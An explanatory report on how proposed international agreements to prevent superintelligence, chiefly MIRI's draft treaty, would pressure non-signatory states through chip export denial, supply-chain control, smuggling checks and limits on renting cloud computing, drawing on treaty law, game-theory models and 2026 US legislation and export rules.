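# Pressure on non-signatory states in international AI agreement designs

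## Why would an AI agreement need to act on states that have not joined?

An international agreement on advanced AI would be a treaty in which states promise to limit how far they, and the companies on their territory, develop the technology. No treaty with such hard limits exists, but since 2023 researchers and campaigners have published designs for one, some of them complete draft texts. Several aim to prevent or postpone superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. The states that sign would form a coalition, and the designers have to decide what its members should do about the states that don't sign, called non-signatories or outsiders.

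### What the agreements would limit

One of the fullest drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the computation used to train AI models, the stocks of chips needed for that training, and some of the research that makes training more efficient.

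Members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22, where a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. The ceiling is low enough to rule out a run like the one for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The rules on chips would apply to anyone who gathers more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place, and would require that hardware to be in a monitored facility. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of an Nvidia H100, a chip built for AI. Sixteen H100-equivalents cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares this amount of hardware to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

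Limits on research are needed because better algorithms would soon make a cap on computation alone ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 1.2 × 10^22 four years later. Members would also have reason to care about research in countries that have not signed, since a method published there can be used anywhere.

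*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists other proposed thresholds, from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, and several of the proposals would require audits or a licence for runs above the line rather than ban them outright. Most of the proposals control computing power, and the paper quotes the usual reason, that it is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Large data centres show up in satellite images and electricity use, a seller can refuse to supply a chip, and inspectors can count the chips they find. Software is much harder to control, because anyone with a copy can pass it on. It also helps that only a handful of companies make the chips and the machines used to manufacture them. Excludability matters most for dealing with outsiders, because a state that admits no inspectors may still depend on others to sell it chips.

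### A treaty binds only the states that accept it

A coalition cannot simply extend its limits to states that have not joined. Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which governs how treaties work, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without that state's consent. Article 35 adds that an obligation binds an outsider only if the parties intend to create it and the outsider expressly accepts it in writing. Rights are easier to confer, since Article 36 presumes the outsider's assent until it indicates otherwise. *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), a legal commentary on the parallel article of a later convention on treaties involving international organisations, describes the rule as a fundamental principle of international law. The rule's drafters argued mainly about its consequences and exceptions, with little dispute over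 the principle itself.

Article 38 leaves one way for a treaty rule to bind states that have not joined. The rule can become customary law once states generally follow it and regard it as law. A ban on large training runs could become custom only after most states had already complied.

Members can change only their own conduct towards an outsider: what they sell to it, what they buy from it, what they let their citizens and companies do there, and what they do to it. MIRI's draft fits this pattern. MIRI summarises Article I as requiring members to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce the ban on non-signatories, but the article does not oblige members to enforce it themselves. The draft also authorises sanctions and, as a last resort, force against anyone building superintelligence, but members cannot remove a non-signatory's legal rights by giving one another permission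 to act.

### Free riding, and the outsider who can undo everything

Economic theory gives good reason to expect some states to stay out. A public good is something that one person can use while leaving as much for everyone else, and that typically nobody can be kept from enjoying (Whiteside, 2009, a review of Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*). The standard example is a lighthouse. A world without uncontrolled superintelligence would also be a public good. A state that refused to sign would be as safe as the members and would keep its AI industry unrestricted, which economists call free riding. Barrett (1999) compares such problems to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither defected. With no authority above states to enforce cooperation, the outcome that is best for all of them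 may not last.

How much harm a free rider does depends on the problem. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* distinguishes global public goods that depend on the combined efforts of all states from those that depend on the states that contribute least. Cutting carbon emissions is the first kind. If a country with one percent of the world's emissions stays out, the rest can still work on the other 99 percent, and each new participant helps a little. Eradicating a disease is the second kind, because one country where the virus still circulates can reinfect the others.

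In a post on what happens if only some countries adopt its draft ban on superintelligence, MIRI argues that a single incautious project outside the coalition would cancel every member's sacrifices if it reached extinction-level capabilities. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), by contrast, is generally credited with keeping the number of nuclear states down, even though India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea left it and did the same. The notes to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, put one superintelligence built by a non-signatory on a par with a mass thermonuclear exchange. By that standard, a superintelligence treaty with the NPT's record would have failed with each of those four countries. MIRI's post describes adherence "at least equal" to the NPT's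 as the ideal, but by the post's own reasoning that may not be enough.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe the same difficulty as a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone. They cite a 2020 count of 72 research programmes in 37 countries aiming at artificial general intelligence (AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks), several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The count is old and measures ambition better than ability. Still, the number of actors matters when one failure is enough. Suppose that five outsiders could build superintelligence and that each had an independent 5 percent chance of trying. The chance that at least one would try is 23 percent, and with twenty such outsiders it is 64 percent.

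In practice, few states could try to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next competitor would likely take a couple of years to catch up. A competitor that reached the present frontier would still be some way short of superintelligence, and they leave open how long the rest would take. The comparison with disease also assumes that a first superintelligence would escape control or give its owner power over everyone else. For lesser harms, such as AI-assisted fraud, each additional member helps a little, much as in an agreement to cut carbon emissions.

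### How an outsider can weaken an agreement

The most obvious danger in MIRI's post is that a state outside the agreement will rush to build superintelligence, believing it can succeed before anyone stops it. Members who noticed would probably try sabotage. If they doubted that sabotage would work, and had chips themselves, they might abandon the agreement and join the race. An outside state can therefore break up the coalition without building anything dangerous, as long as members believe it might.

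Members can also use non-signatory states to cheat. A government could secretly move forbidden work to a country without inspections, and that possibility alone gives other members a reason for distrust. Researchers may also move there on their own. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to restrict, so a few departures could significantly help a small programme abroad.

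Work on algorithms and chips would continue outside the agreement, and each advance would shrink the cluster that a dangerous project needs. MIRI thinks a state short of chips would need many years to cancel the coalition's advantage through such advances. At the threefold yearly rate of improvement, better algorithms would make up for a hundredfold shortage of chips in a little over four years, so MIRI's estimate depends on how much the shortage slows research. If a non-member produced a model more capable than any the members have, just running it could be dangerous, and limits on training would come too late.

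Companies outside the coalition also avoid its compliance costs, so they can undercut companies inside. Firms in countries that are still deciding would see this and lobby their governments against joining. Firms that hope to get close to superintelligence would lobby hardest, because they would keep the profits if they succeeded but share the damage with the whole world if they failed.

The coalition has to pay to monitor states outside the agreement, even harmless ones. This cost is highest at the start, when there are many outsiders to monitor and few members to share the expense. MIRI expects small states to be the most hesitant because of this cost, which is large relative to their economies, and because they have little intelligence capacity of their own. MIRI therefore proposes that the major powers pay for the early monitoring.

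A shortage of chips would considerably hinder the non-signatory's own AI programme and its cheaper AI services, which also need hardware to run. It would have much less effect on emigrants, who take their knowledge with them.

### Would states that understood the danger need any pressure?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think that an agreement would need little enforcement of any kind. They respond to the argument that the United States must build superintelligence before China does, which assumes that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and well informed. They reply that a race would be ruinous on those same assumptions. Rivals would have reason to attack before the project was finished, haste would make losing control of the system more likely, and whoever did control it could overturn democracy at home.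 A state that understood this would race only if it believed that others were racing.

Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma and illustrate it with numbers. Two states that both hold back get 10 each, and two that both race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does best by matching its rival, getting 10 instead of 2 if the rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. If a state believes with probability *p* that its rival will hold back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one ninth, or about 11 percent. Because these payoffs require so little trust, they think verification could be far from perfect and the prospect of war might be "enforcement enough".

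This is a good argument where states share the fear. But Katzke and Futerman assume well-informed states without arguing that they exist, because they have the United States and China in mind and aim to turn the racers' own premises against them. The result no longer holds if one player has different beliefs. A government confident that it could control superintelligence might value racing alone at 12 instead of 2. It would then do better by racing whatever the other side did, however much it trusted that side. Katzke and Futerman partly answer this by arguing that a state unaware of what superintelligence could do has no motive to race for it. Their answer doesn't cover governments that see the potential gains but discount the danger, or companies, which can want the profits without any view on military advantage.

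In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) show that a state's choice to race or pause depends heavily on how bad it believes uncontrolled superintelligence would be. In their model of two states, a safe victory is worth 1, uncontrolled superintelligence is a loss of *C*, and a state that wins by racing runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When the contest is winner-takes-all and there is little technical uncertainty, their formulas imply that two evenly matched states will each answer a pause with a pause only if *C* is above about 1.6. For a state far behind the leader, the threshold is about 4.2, because cutting corners can multiply its small chance of winning more than fourfold. Roussel and colleagues call it "Subversion" when the leader pauses and the laggard races. A non-signatory facing a coalition that has stopped is in much the same position as the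 laggard, and it races if it puts *C* near zero. The model gives both states the same *C* and has no third player. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work and expect that more players would make restraint harder to sustain.

Disbelief in the risks is also a realistic possibility. Rendall and colleagues write that the Trump administration, while pursuing "global AI dominance", has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be properly aligned, meaning that its aims would match those of its makers. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt. A coalition led by those two could form only after both had changed their minds. Scher and colleagues expect most other countries to follow once they understand the risks, but they keep sanctions in reserve for those that do not, and the evidence from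 these models supports that choice.

The designers therefore want measures that work on a state regardless of what it believes. Under chip denial, members jointly refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the machines that make them, so that an outsider that wants to build superintelligence lacks the hardware. Trade penalties, from import bans on outsiders' AI services to wider sanctions, make staying out expensive. Membership benefits, such as use of the coalition's computing clusters and technical help for poorer countries, are available only to states that join.

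## How would a coalition keep AI chips from states outside it?

Chip denial works only if a state outside the coalition can neither make AI chips itself nor buy them from another state outside it. In 2026 no country can make the best chips alone. China comes closest to having a complete chip industry of its own, so the success of chip denial depends heavily on whether China is a member.

### Who makes AI chips

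Several companies in different countries help make each AI chip. Nvidia, an American company, designs the vast majority of these chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the logic chip, the part that does the calculating. Scher and colleagues estimated that TSMC made around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips in 2025, and thought that only two or three plants could run the manufacturing process used for most AI chips.

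TSMC in turn needs lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet light, and ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes machines that use it. ASML's machines depend on lenses from Zeiss in Germany and lasers from Cymer in California.

Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung dominate this market, and the American company Micron is third. The last step is packaging, which joins the processor and the memory on a base of very dense wiring. TSMC does this for Nvidia as well.

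Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks that an agreement to withhold AI chips would need the active help of only five supplier countries: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have between one and three manufacturers, while each export-controlled civilian good with nuclear uses has between 6 and 59.

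Suppliers are easier to organise when there are few of them, but each one's participation matters more. If the Netherlands stayed out of a coalition led by the United States and China, ASML could sell a state outside the coalition a machine that no other company makes, unless the United States and Germany cut off ASML's supply of parts.

### How far China's own production has come

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimated in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (September 2026) that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Because Huawei's chips are also much weaker, their total computing power would equal that of 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, does arithmetic about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping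 in 2022.

American-led export controls stop SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that makes most of Huawei's new processors, from buying extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. With older machines, SMIC fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia's newest chips use. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030.

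SMIC's production volume is less of a constraint on Huawei. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC's advanced capacity would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, and estimated that 20,000 wafers would be enough to make millions of Huawei's processor dies each month.

Memory is Huawei's main constraint. Epoch AI estimates that half of its 2026 chips use slower memory. Another 430,000 use foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in by the end of 2025, and 80,000 use memory smuggled in since then. Only 240,000 would contain Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and that estimate may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making this memory in volume. Epoch AI expects that Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's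 through 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese memory alone.

The shortage has raised prices. Huawei raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), which cites Reuters. Epoch AI gives a similar price, about $40,000, for Nvidia's B300, which has nearly seven times the Ascend's peak speed.

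Chinese state media are more optimistic. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, reported that Huawei expects to launch its next Ascend chip in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. An earlier launch would give Huawei better chips sooner, but the company would still need memory for them.

MIRI's draft has China as a founding member, which would close off the only plausible alternative source of AI chips. A coalition of America and its allies would leave that source open. Chinese buyers currently want more chips than Huawei can make, so Huawei has few to export. Still, 1 percent of its 2026 output would be 8,800 H100-equivalents, and Beijing might let a friendly government have that many.

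### What members could sell under MIRI's draft

Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues puts a technical body in charge of following every new AI chip from the factory until someone installs it in a declared, monitored facility. Members would have to stop production at any plant where such tracking was not possible. The rules for sales depend on the goods and on the buyer:

| Goods | Sale to another member | Sale to an outsider |
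|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval, with tracking | Presumption of denial |
| Machines for making AI chips | Only if the Executive Council agrees by consensus | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips, and machines for making them | No restriction | Only if the technical body authorises and tracks it |

The Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, so either could block a transfer of chipmaking machines to anyone. The council would weigh the risk of the receiving country diverting the machines or leaving the agreement. China would still need American consent to buy ASML's best machines after joining, so it would be accepting by treaty a restriction it now opposes.

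The draft is stricter about chipmaking machines than about chips because AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years, while a factory can keep making new ones for many more. If chips last four years, a country that buys 100,000 of them gets 400,000 chip-years of computing. A factory that makes 100,000 chips a year for ten years provides ten times as much, and the coalition can't cut off that supply by refusing to sell more chips. Scher and colleagues are especially worried about a state that joins, builds up a chip industry with the members' help, and then withdraws. Because of this caution, joining would get a country chips but not necessarily a chip industry, which is what some governments most want.

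The draft covers ordinary advanced chips, such as those in phones, because some of the same manufacturing processes produce both these and AI chips. A finished AI chip is easy to recognise from its large high-bandwidth memory and its specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, but what a factory will make in five years is harder to predict. Tracking ordinary chips would be an enormous job, however. Belfield cites an estimate that state-of-the-art AI chips are less than 1 percent of all high-end chips, and would mostly leave the rest alone.

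Scher and colleagues count the right to own and make chips as a reason to join, since members can do both without provoking a "protective response" from other states. Non-members could still rent chips located in member countries, though the notes to the draft suggest banning that too if necessary.

A presumption of denial is also weaker than a ban, because officials can make exceptions. Earlier agreements differ in how many exceptions they allow. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, members may sell the most dangerous listed chemicals only to one another. Since 2000 the same rule has covered a second list of chemicals, which have some commercial uses. For a third list, of chemicals that industry uses in bulk, a non-member's government must certify what the buyer will do with them. The convention has 193 members, so it now restricts trade with only a handful of states.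 Nuclear exporters were more willing to make exceptions. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's nuclear test of 1974, and from 1992 they agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to the five recognised nuclear powers and to states that opened all their nuclear sites to international inspection. India did not meet this condition, but in 2008, at American urging, the group exempted it in return for inspections of its civilian sites and a promise to continue its pause in testing. India kept its weapons and stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A large country with allies among the chip-supplying states could reasonably hope for a similar exemption.

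### Selling chips on conditions

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would tie chip sales to a country's safety practices. An international agency would set rules for the most advanced AI and check whether countries followed them. Members could export large quantities of state-of-the-art chips only to countries that had made a verifiable commitment to the rules and that the agency had found compliant. A country that failed the check could try again later.

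Belfield argues that suppliers would cooperate because they would have put costly rules on their own companies and would not want a "compute haven", the AI equivalent of a tax haven, to undercut them. This argument is persuasive for governments that have such rules, but weaker for a supplier whose main interest is selling chips.

Belfield also concedes that the plan would encourage smuggling and domestic chip industries, and that countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it as a club of the privileged. China might see it as hostile, but Belfield replies that American controls already deny China advanced chips, and the agreement would offer it a way to regain access.

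The "pause button" proposal in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) rejects a complete ban on sales in favour of control lists, advance approval and a quota for each buyer. An international council would sort buyers into classes, and national export agencies would then decide on each licence based on the chip, the buyer, the purpose and the number of chips. The proposal would also cap world production of AI chips and track the machines and materials used to make them, including process gases and the glass masks that carry circuit patterns.

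Under this system, a hospital in a non-signatory state could in principle buy a few chips, while a military laboratory in the same city could not. That spares harmless users, but it also gives the hospital's government less reason to join and requires export officials to know a great deal about customers in countries where they can't inspect. For preventing superintelligence, MIRI's simpler rule seems safer. If the aim is to spread safety standards among countries that mostly want AI for commerce, Belfield's conditions give those countries something definite to work towards.

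### The American data centre bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the US Senate in March 2026. The bill, now before Congress, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres in the United States until Congress passes a set of laws on AI. Section 4 would also ban exports of computing hardware to any country without "comparable" laws in force.

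The ban would cover chips and products that contain them, but only for use in AI data centres or for training or running AI models at scale. Phones and office computers would be exempt. The machines in chip factories, which MIRI's draft restricts more than any other goods, would apparently be exempt too. The ban would start on the day the bill became law, and it has no exception for allies.

Few countries, if any, could meet the condition soon. The laws that would end the American moratorium include government approval of AI products before release, measures to prevent job losses from AI, and the sharing of AI companies' wealth with the public. They would also bar new data centres from raising electricity bills, worsening climate change or receiving subsidies, and require them to create union jobs. The bill does not specify how closely a foreign law must match. If the Commerce Department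 read "comparable" strictly, Japan and Britain would lose access along with everyone else. Exports would nearly stop, and the rule would do little to separate cautious countries from reckless ones.

The sponsors see the export ban as a way to stop countries racing to be first to eliminate jobs or to build an AI "that destroys the planet", according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026). A later Sanders bill is closer to the treaty designs. Under that bill, American policy would be to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence, according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders).

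The data centre bill has not become law. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June, and LegiScan's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), lists 15 sponsors, all Democrats. On 17 November, two weeks after the Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, a group of sitting and newly elected House members called for its passage, as the Times Republican reported in *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, and President Trump, whose administration wants more data centres, could veto it if it passed.

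### Chips that outsiders already have

Refusing to sell new chips to states outside the coalition would not affect the chips they already have. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72 percent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including China's own chips. A coalition led by those two countries would therefore start with more than four fifths of the total, and some of the remaining 18 percent or so is in countries that would probably join.

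Scher and colleagues say that AI chips typically last "only a few years", so a state outside the coalition would gradually lose its stock once sales stopped. If chips last four years, a country that had 100,000 H100s when sales stopped might lose a quarter of its remaining chips each year.

The surviving chips would also fall behind newer ones. Epoch AI's figures imply that the average Nvidia chip of 2026 has 3.9 times the computing power of an H100, which came out four years earlier. That is an improvement of about 40 percent a year. But better algorithms would help the outsider, and Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain from them.

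| Years after sales stop | H100s still working | New chips with the same power | H100s needed at the start to match them, if algorithms improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 75,000 | 53,000 | 225,000 |
| 2 | 56,000 | 29,000 | 506,000 |
| 4 | 32,000 | 8,000 | 2,560,000 |

The third column is based on the assumptions that the H100 counts as a new chip at the start and that chips keep improving at the same pace. After four years, the outsider in this example has the equivalent of 8,000 up-to-date chips. This supports Belfield's claim that chips are hard to stockpile. A company that can't buy new chips will soon be unable to compete with companies that can.

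This matters less to a coalition that wants to prevent superintelligence altogether. If members have stopped their own largest training runs, the outsider no longer has to keep up with an advancing frontier, and the coalition's concern is how much the outsider can do with the hardware it has. The last column shows that amount growing about 25-fold in four years, even though two thirds of the chips disappear.

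The last column is probably too pessimistic for the coalition, because members would restrict research on algorithms and a small isolated programme would make slower progress than the whole world does now. But progress would have to slow a great deal, because even with a quarter of its chips failing each year, the outsider gains ground if its algorithms improve by more than a third a year.

The assumed rate of loss may also be too high. Companies often replace chips that still work because newer ones are cheaper to run. A government with no replacements would keep using the old ones. If only one chip in ten failed each year, 66,000 would be left after four years and 35,000 after ten.

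A reduced stock would also remain far above the draft's limits. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP. The 32,000 remaining chips could do the same computation in about nine hours if the work divided perfectly among them. Denying chips to an outsider can limit how much its hardware grows, but shrinking a large existing stock to a harmless size would take many years.

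Denying chips to outside states would take effect faster if the chips needed regular permission to run. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a licence that lets a chip do a fixed amount of computation before it must be renewed. An authority could refuse renewal if the chip had moved to a prohibited country. They think a version in firmware, the software built into a device, could be ready within a year, but they rate its resistance to tampering as low. Hardware versions would be more secure but take longer to develop. A coalition would have to build either version into chips before selling them, because outsiders would have no reason to install it on chips they already own.

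### Smuggling and location checks

American export controls on China, which began in 2022, provide the best evidence of how many chips get past a ban. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The range is wide because nobody records these shipments honestly, so Epoch has to infer them from indirect evidence such as trade statistics. For example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it.

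These numbers undermine Belfield's 2024 judgement that diversion was "relatively small and insignificant". The 660,000 H100-equivalents were a very large addition for China, though they equal only about 3 percent of what Nvidia is expected to ship in 2026 alone. A leak that suppliers hardly notice could likewise multiply the computing power of any outsider with few chips of its own.

A coalition like the one MIRI proposes would have some advantages over the present controls. China, the largest destination for smuggled chips, would be a member. Transit countries that joined would have to track the chips, and members would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. But a small outsider would need far fewer chips than China does, so even a much tighter system might let enough through.

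Belfield would start with a register of who owns each chip, then add random audits, and only then add checks built into the hardware. Belfield thinks reports from as few as six companies, including Nvidia, TSMC and the largest cloud providers, would be enough to set up the register. The best-developed hardware check measures how long a chip takes to answer a coded message. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick answer proves the chip is within a certain distance of the sender.

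Present export controls do not include any such check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering review from April, points out that the controls depend on officials being able to confirm who is using a chip after its sale and to detect diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either. For more ambitious devices, such as meters inside the chip that count its operations, the review cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years to spread them widely enough, or five and a half to eight years in total. As of 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant recent progress on security features of this sort.

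Until then, a coalition would have to rely on sales records and inspectors. Inspectors can find that a chip is missing from a member's data centre, but they cannot follow it into a country that refuses them entry. A working location check would help mainly by alerting the coalition sooner. The coalition could then trace the chip to its last registered owner and stop sales to that buyer before the next shipment.

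## Can outsiders still rent computing power or use members' AI models?

Companies can rent AI chips by the hour from cloud providers instead of buying them. The customer sends programs and data and receives the results over the internet. The chips stay in the provider's data centre, so a ban on selling them to a country does not stop customers there from renting them.

For four years, American export controls on China stopped Chinese companies from legally buying Nvidia's best chips but let them rent those chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs the controls, had decided in January 2009 that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. It repeated this view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley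 Rein. The bureau did not narrow the gap until November 2026.

### Rented chips, finished models and downloaded weights

A customer who rents chips can run almost any program on them, including one that trains a new model. A customer who pays for access to a finished model can do less, sending it questions or tasks, often through an API (a connection that lets one program use another). The model runs on computers its developer controls, so the developer can read the requests and close the account. The customer can still save the answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation.

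Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own hardware, copy it, and change it with further training. The developer can't see or stop any of this. A coalition could cut off rented chips or access to a model within a day, but it can't take back weights that people have already copied.

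### MIRI would let outsiders rent, under supervision

Outsiders could still rent computing power under the draft by Scher and colleagues. Article I would let only members "own or operate" AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them, but rented chips would be in member states, where the coalition's technical body would already be monitoring them. Under the draft's notes, members could ban renting "if need be", along with outsiders' use of members' models through APIs.

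An outsider's training run on rented chips would have to follow the same rules as a member's. The host country would have to report any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance and give the technical body access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only methods on an approved list. Many companies would not want to show their code and data to either government.

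Customers who only wanted to run existing models would get access more easily. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model. The technical body could require slow network cables in some data centres, so that the chips there could run models but not train large ones. It could also measure the chips' power use and rerun a sample of the declared work to verify the declarations.

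This supervision has two weak points. First, runs below 10^22 FLOP need no report, and a customer with 16 H100s could finish one in about a week. Second, a customer could train a model to just under that limit in one country, then move the weights to another country and continue training. The draft would presumably count this as a single run, but inspectors would notice only if they knew that the same customer was responsible for both parts.

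The other weak point is the use of finished models. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new AI than to check that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not seem obviously capable of speeding up that research much. That judgement is out of date, because the leading AI companies now use their models for part of their own research. A coalition formed today would have to monitor both what outsiders train and what they ask rented models to do.

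### Would a ban on renting work better?

Supervised renting reduces an outsider's need for its own chips. If hospitals, banks and universities in a non-signatory state can rent the computing power they need, its government has less reason to pay smugglers or subsidise a chip industry. The coalition also learns who is asking for large amounts of computing power. Finally, a supplier can end a customer's access to rented chips immediately by closing the account, whereas exported chips keep working for years after sales stop.

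A cautious government would see that last point as a reason to want its own chips anyway. If it rents from the coalition, the coalition can switch off the country's AI services in a dispute. Supervised access is therefore likely to satisfy governments that mainly want cheap AI, but much less likely to satisfy those that want independence or a military programme.

The main argument for a ban is that renting weakens the reward for joining. MIRI describes use of the coalition's computing clusters as a natural incentive for members. But if outsiders can rent the same clusters, the incentive is only whatever better terms members get. If members paid $2 an hour for a chip and outsiders paid $3, a country that used 10,000 chips all year would save about $88 million by joining, which is little for a large economy. Under a ban, that country would lose the use of all 10,000 chips if it stayed out.

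A ban adds more pressure when no other state outside the coalition can sell the outsider what members withhold. In MIRI's design, the coalition includes both China and the United States, which have most of the world's AI computing power, so an outsider would have few other places to rent. If only the United States and its allies formed the coalition, customers could turn to Chinese cloud companies. Those companies are short of chips, so they couldn't serve everyone at once, but the new customers would help pay for China's own chip industry. The coalition would also no longer see what these customers were doing.

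MIRI's approach of allowing supervised renting first and keeping the ban as a threat seems right for a coalition that includes China. The threat becomes stronger over time, because a country has more to lose once its businesses rely on rented chips. The coalition could also stop short of a full ban by letting outsiders run finished models but not train new ones.

### What a ban on renting would require

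A chip seller needs to know where each shipment is going, whereas a cloud company that must refuse customers from certain countries needs to know who its customers are, which an email address and a credit card don't establish. The cloud company also has to find out who ultimately owns or controls each customer (the beneficial owner), since a company from a non-signatory state could rent through a subsidiary in a member state.

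The closest existing model is the new American rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China. The rule does not treat renting itself as an export. The bureau calls AI "super intelligence" throughout the rule, following an executive order, but the rule covers AI chips in general and has no special connection with superintelligence in MIRI's sense.

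Officials will decide on licences case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. Data centres that were already serving such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. To use this exemption, a data centre has to know both who its customer is and what the customer is running.

The rule applies only above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing speed, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. An H100 has 15,824 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At the speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, 760 H100s would reach their draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days.

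That threshold may suit the American aim of keeping Chinese companies from training the most advanced models, which takes far more computation. A coalition enforcing MIRI's limits would need a much lower one. If it used 16 H100-equivalents, the level at which the draft begins to require monitoring, the threshold would be one forty-seventh of the American one, and cloud companies would have to investigate many small businesses and university laboratories.

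A threshold also gives customers a reason to divide their orders. The American rule adds together the computing power of data centres linked by a network. A customer could apparently still stay below the threshold by renting from several unconnected companies, though training one model across them would be slow and difficult. Detecting this would require either customer records shared between the companies or a central register of large customers.

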